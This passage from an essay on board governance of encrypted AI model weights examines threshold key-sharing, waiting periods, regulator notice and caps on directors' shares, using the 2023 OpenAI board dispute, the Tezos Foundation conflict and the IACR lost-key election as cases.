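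Re-encrypting is also risky. For those 17 minutes a machine holds the readable weights, and whoever runs the machine could copy them. If the company already has the model running on its servers, it can also encrypt that copy with a new key without asking any keyholder. This helps when a director has disappeared, but it also lets an executive bypass a director.

The problem is easier to solve for digital money because a network of computers has to accept every transfer. In the custody design described in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, moving money generally takes both a secret share and a separate signing key, and the network checks for both. A board could adopt something similar by giving each director a personal share and a credential that the company cancels when the director leaves office. The company could then disable a departed director's share without being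 able to use it. But opening a file doesn't require a network's approval, so former directors who had a copy of the file and enough shares could decrypt it on their own computer without the credential.

### Waiting periods and notice to a regulator

A company could make new directors wait before they receive their key shares. If the old keyholders kept theirs in the meantime, a controller who replaced the board would not have the weights the next day. In the 2023 example, a five-day wait from 29 November would have ended on 4 December, and a 21-day wait on 20 December.

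Five days is enough time for reporters to notice, but probably not for a court to act. Even if a judge is willing to rule within days, someone first has to learn of the problem, hire lawyers and gather evidence. Twenty-one days makes a court challenge realistic, and it matches the notice California's attorney general already gets before certain changes at OpenAI.

The length of the wait matters less than who enforces it. The mathematics of key shares does not enforce a waiting period, so any group of old keyholders large enough to open the file can also hand it over early. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three of the necessary four shares. D'Angelo, who was staying on the board, could have ended the wait on the first evening by supplying the fourth, whether it was set at five days or 21.

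A company can fix this by splitting the key into two parts that are both required, giving one to an outside custodian and dividing the other among the directors. The custodian's contract forbids it from using its part during the waiting period. This also helps in the opposite case, when a court or an attorney general has just removed a reckless board. Without the custodian, the removed directors would have working shares for another 21 days.

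The drawback is that nobody can open the file during the wait, even if an attack has wiped the company's servers. Boards also change for innocent reasons. OpenAI added directors in July and again in September 2026, and a 21-day freeze each time would have locked its stored models for 42 days that summer, compared with ten days under the shorter wait. A more sensible rule would freeze the file only when enough shares to form a blocking group change hands within, say, three months. Otherwise, only the new director would have to wait.

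Notice to a regulator would work best alongside a freeze. OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general could extend their agreement to cover any change of keyholders. The new board in 2023 was public knowledge, so a notice would have been useful for details, such as who was to receive key shares and whether the old shares still worked, and for giving the attorney general time to object. Without a freeze, the attorney general would have learned of the handover only after it happened.

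Notifying the attorney general causes delay and can also weaken accountability. If the office does nothing, which is most likely when it is busy, the company can later say that the state had its chance to object. The notice would also put a list of keyholders in a government file, where a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service might find it.

### A cap on directors' shares

Another remedy is to give directors only some of the shares. Suppose a company issues nine and gives three to directors:

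| Threshold | Smallest blocking group | Three directors acting together | The other six acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | Can neither open nor block | Can open |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | Can neither open nor block | Can open |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | Can block | Can block but not open |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | Can block, with one to spare | Can block but not open |

Seven is the lowest threshold at which the directors can keep the file closed by refusing together, because the six other keyholders would need at least one director's share to open it. If an executive captured the board, the directors' three shares would be four short of the threshold.

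The other six should not all come from the same group. If three were security staff and three were people outside the company, any seven shares would have to include at least one from each group, since two groups together have only six. Under this arrangement in 2023, the new board and the staff would have had six shares by the end of November, and Altman would have needed one more, from an outsider. It would therefore have been very important that none of the outsiders worked for Microsoft.

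A captured board could still refuse to open a stored model for an outside safety test, or to let the company recover a model after an attack. The other keyholders couldn't replace the captured directors' shares, because issuing new shares takes seven keyholders and there are only six others. Changing these numbers wouldn't solve the problem. If the others had enough shares to replace the directors' shares, they could also open the file without the directors, who would then have no veto. A court could order the directors to cooperate if someone could show that they were acting in bad faith.

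Tezos Domains, which provides readable names for accounts on the Tezos blockchain, has used a cap of this kind. Seven keyholders control its software, and four must approve any change, including to the list of keyholders. Two came from the development team and five from other projects that use the service. The cap protects users by preventing the two insiders from acting alone, but it doesn't let them block a change that the others support.

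A cap weakens accountability because most keyholders are then not directors. The chief executive can fire staff, and outsiders owe the company only what their contracts require. The five outside keyholders at Tezos Domains came from projects with an interest in its success, which gave them a reason to do the job well but no legal duty to.

### The Tezos Foundation

The Tezos blockchain project had its own boardroom fight over locked assets. Its founders, Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, raised $232 million in digital currency in July 2017, and a Swiss nonprofit, the Tezos Foundation, held the money. By October the Breitmans were in open conflict with the foundation's president, Johann Gevers. His opponents accused him of misrepresenting a bonus he wanted to give himself, but he denied it.

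The foundation couldn't spend the money on its own, because an outside broker, Bitcoin Suisse, had to countersign every transaction. In Swissinfo's *‘Your money is safe,’ Tezos broker tells investors*, the broker's chief executive, Niklas Nikolajsen, said that if somebody tried to send the funds to the Bahamas, the broker could alert the board and prevent the transfer. In its *Statement Concerning The Tezos Crowd Contribution And The Tezos Foundation* (2018), Bitcoin Suisse said that no funds had been lost as far as it knew, and declined to comment on the foundation's internal affairs.

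It is less clear who held the other keys. The investors' complaint in *MacDonald v Dynamic Ledger Solutions* (2017) quotes the foundation's website on a "multisignature procedure" that involved a secure location and several checks. The investors could allege only that "an unknown combination" of the defendants controlled the money. All three directors were defendants, so some may have held keys, but the complaint doesn't establish this.

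One of the three directors, Guido Schmitz-Krummacher, resigned in December, frustrated by the infighting and how much of his time it took up, Stecklow and Neghaiwi reported for Reuters. The Swiss supervisor of foundations gave the other two until the end of January to replace him. If they had failed, it could have taken control of the foundation, according to Swissinfo's *Tensions remain as Tezos Foundation replaces director*. They agreed on Lars Haussmann, a professional trustee, on the last day.

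Meanwhile, investors had petitioned for Gevers to leave, and in February their leader, Ryan Jesperson, set up a rival foundation. Fortune (2018) reported on 22 February that Jesperson was replacing Gevers as president. The other original director left too, and by the following Monday the board had seven members. All but Haussmann came from the rival foundation, according to Swissinfo.

Six new directors had taken office in five days. Someone trying to capture the board would hope to install directors that quickly, but these newcomers wanted to get the project moving. Bitcoin Suisse's key didn't depend on who sat on the board. The new directors could presumably have ended its contract, but they would have needed its signature to move the money to a different arrangement. This is the best evidence that an outside keyholder can outlast a board, although nobody seems to have tried to misuse the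 funds, and Bitcoin Suisse's statements don't mention it ever refusing to sign.

The veto could prevent a theft, but it couldn't get the developers paid. According to finews.asia's *Tezos*, Gevers said that the foundation's bank had frozen the foundation's funds in October and that the foundation had only recently regained access. The dispute delayed the project by at least two months. Holding the key also exposed the broker to legal trouble. Swissinfo reported that investors named both Bitcoin Suisse and Nikolajsen in a lawsuit. An outsider asked to hold a share of an AI company's key would want the company to cover their legal costs, and would then depend on the company for money.

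Gevers also complained that the Breitmans' company controlled the foundation's websites and email servers, so the foundation's directors couldn't communicate confidentially. At OpenAI, Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email for a similar reason. Directors who hold the keys should be able to discuss a refusal on servers the chief executive doesn't control.

### A lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders online with Helios, a system that encrypts the votes. In 2025, three trustees each held a key, and counting the votes required all three keys. The trustees were Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore, according to the board minutes (IACR, 2025). All three were board members, the first two elected as directors and Fiore appointed.

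Voting ended on 16 November, and two trustees supplied their part of the decryption, but Yung, one of the inventors of proactive resharing, had lost his key. The association called it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and had to cancel the election for three directors and four officers. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that Yung resigned as a trustee, that Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him, and that the members voted again between 21 November and 20 December.

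The association had wanted to prevent any two trustees from reading the votes together. For the second election it required only two of the three keys (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*), so two trustees could now do so. One of Schneier's readers asked about this, and another suggested requiring three keys out of five, which would have kept the original protection and tolerated two losses.

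Suppose that each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of losing a share before anyone notices, independently of the others. The chance that too few remain to open the file is then:

| Scheme | Keyholders who can collude to open it | Losses that lock it for good | Chance of a permanent lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.8% |

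The nine-share scheme is about as likely to fail as a two-of-three scheme, and it takes seven people to misuse it. These figures depend heavily on the shares failing independently. If the company keeps all nine devices in one building, a fire there could destroy every share.

Regular checks would reduce the risk further, because keyholders who discover a loss in time can issue a replacement. A company could ask each keyholder every quarter to prove that the device still works, without opening anything. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told The New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers", according to a comment by one of Schneier's readers. Directors who are bankers or retired generals are unlikely to do better without help. That help would probably come from the company's security staff, who would then know a lot about the directors'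 devices.

The association lost about five weeks. A developer that locked itself out of its only copy of a model would have to retrain it, which could take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could prevent this by keeping a second copy under a different key, but then whoever controlled that key could use the model without the directors.
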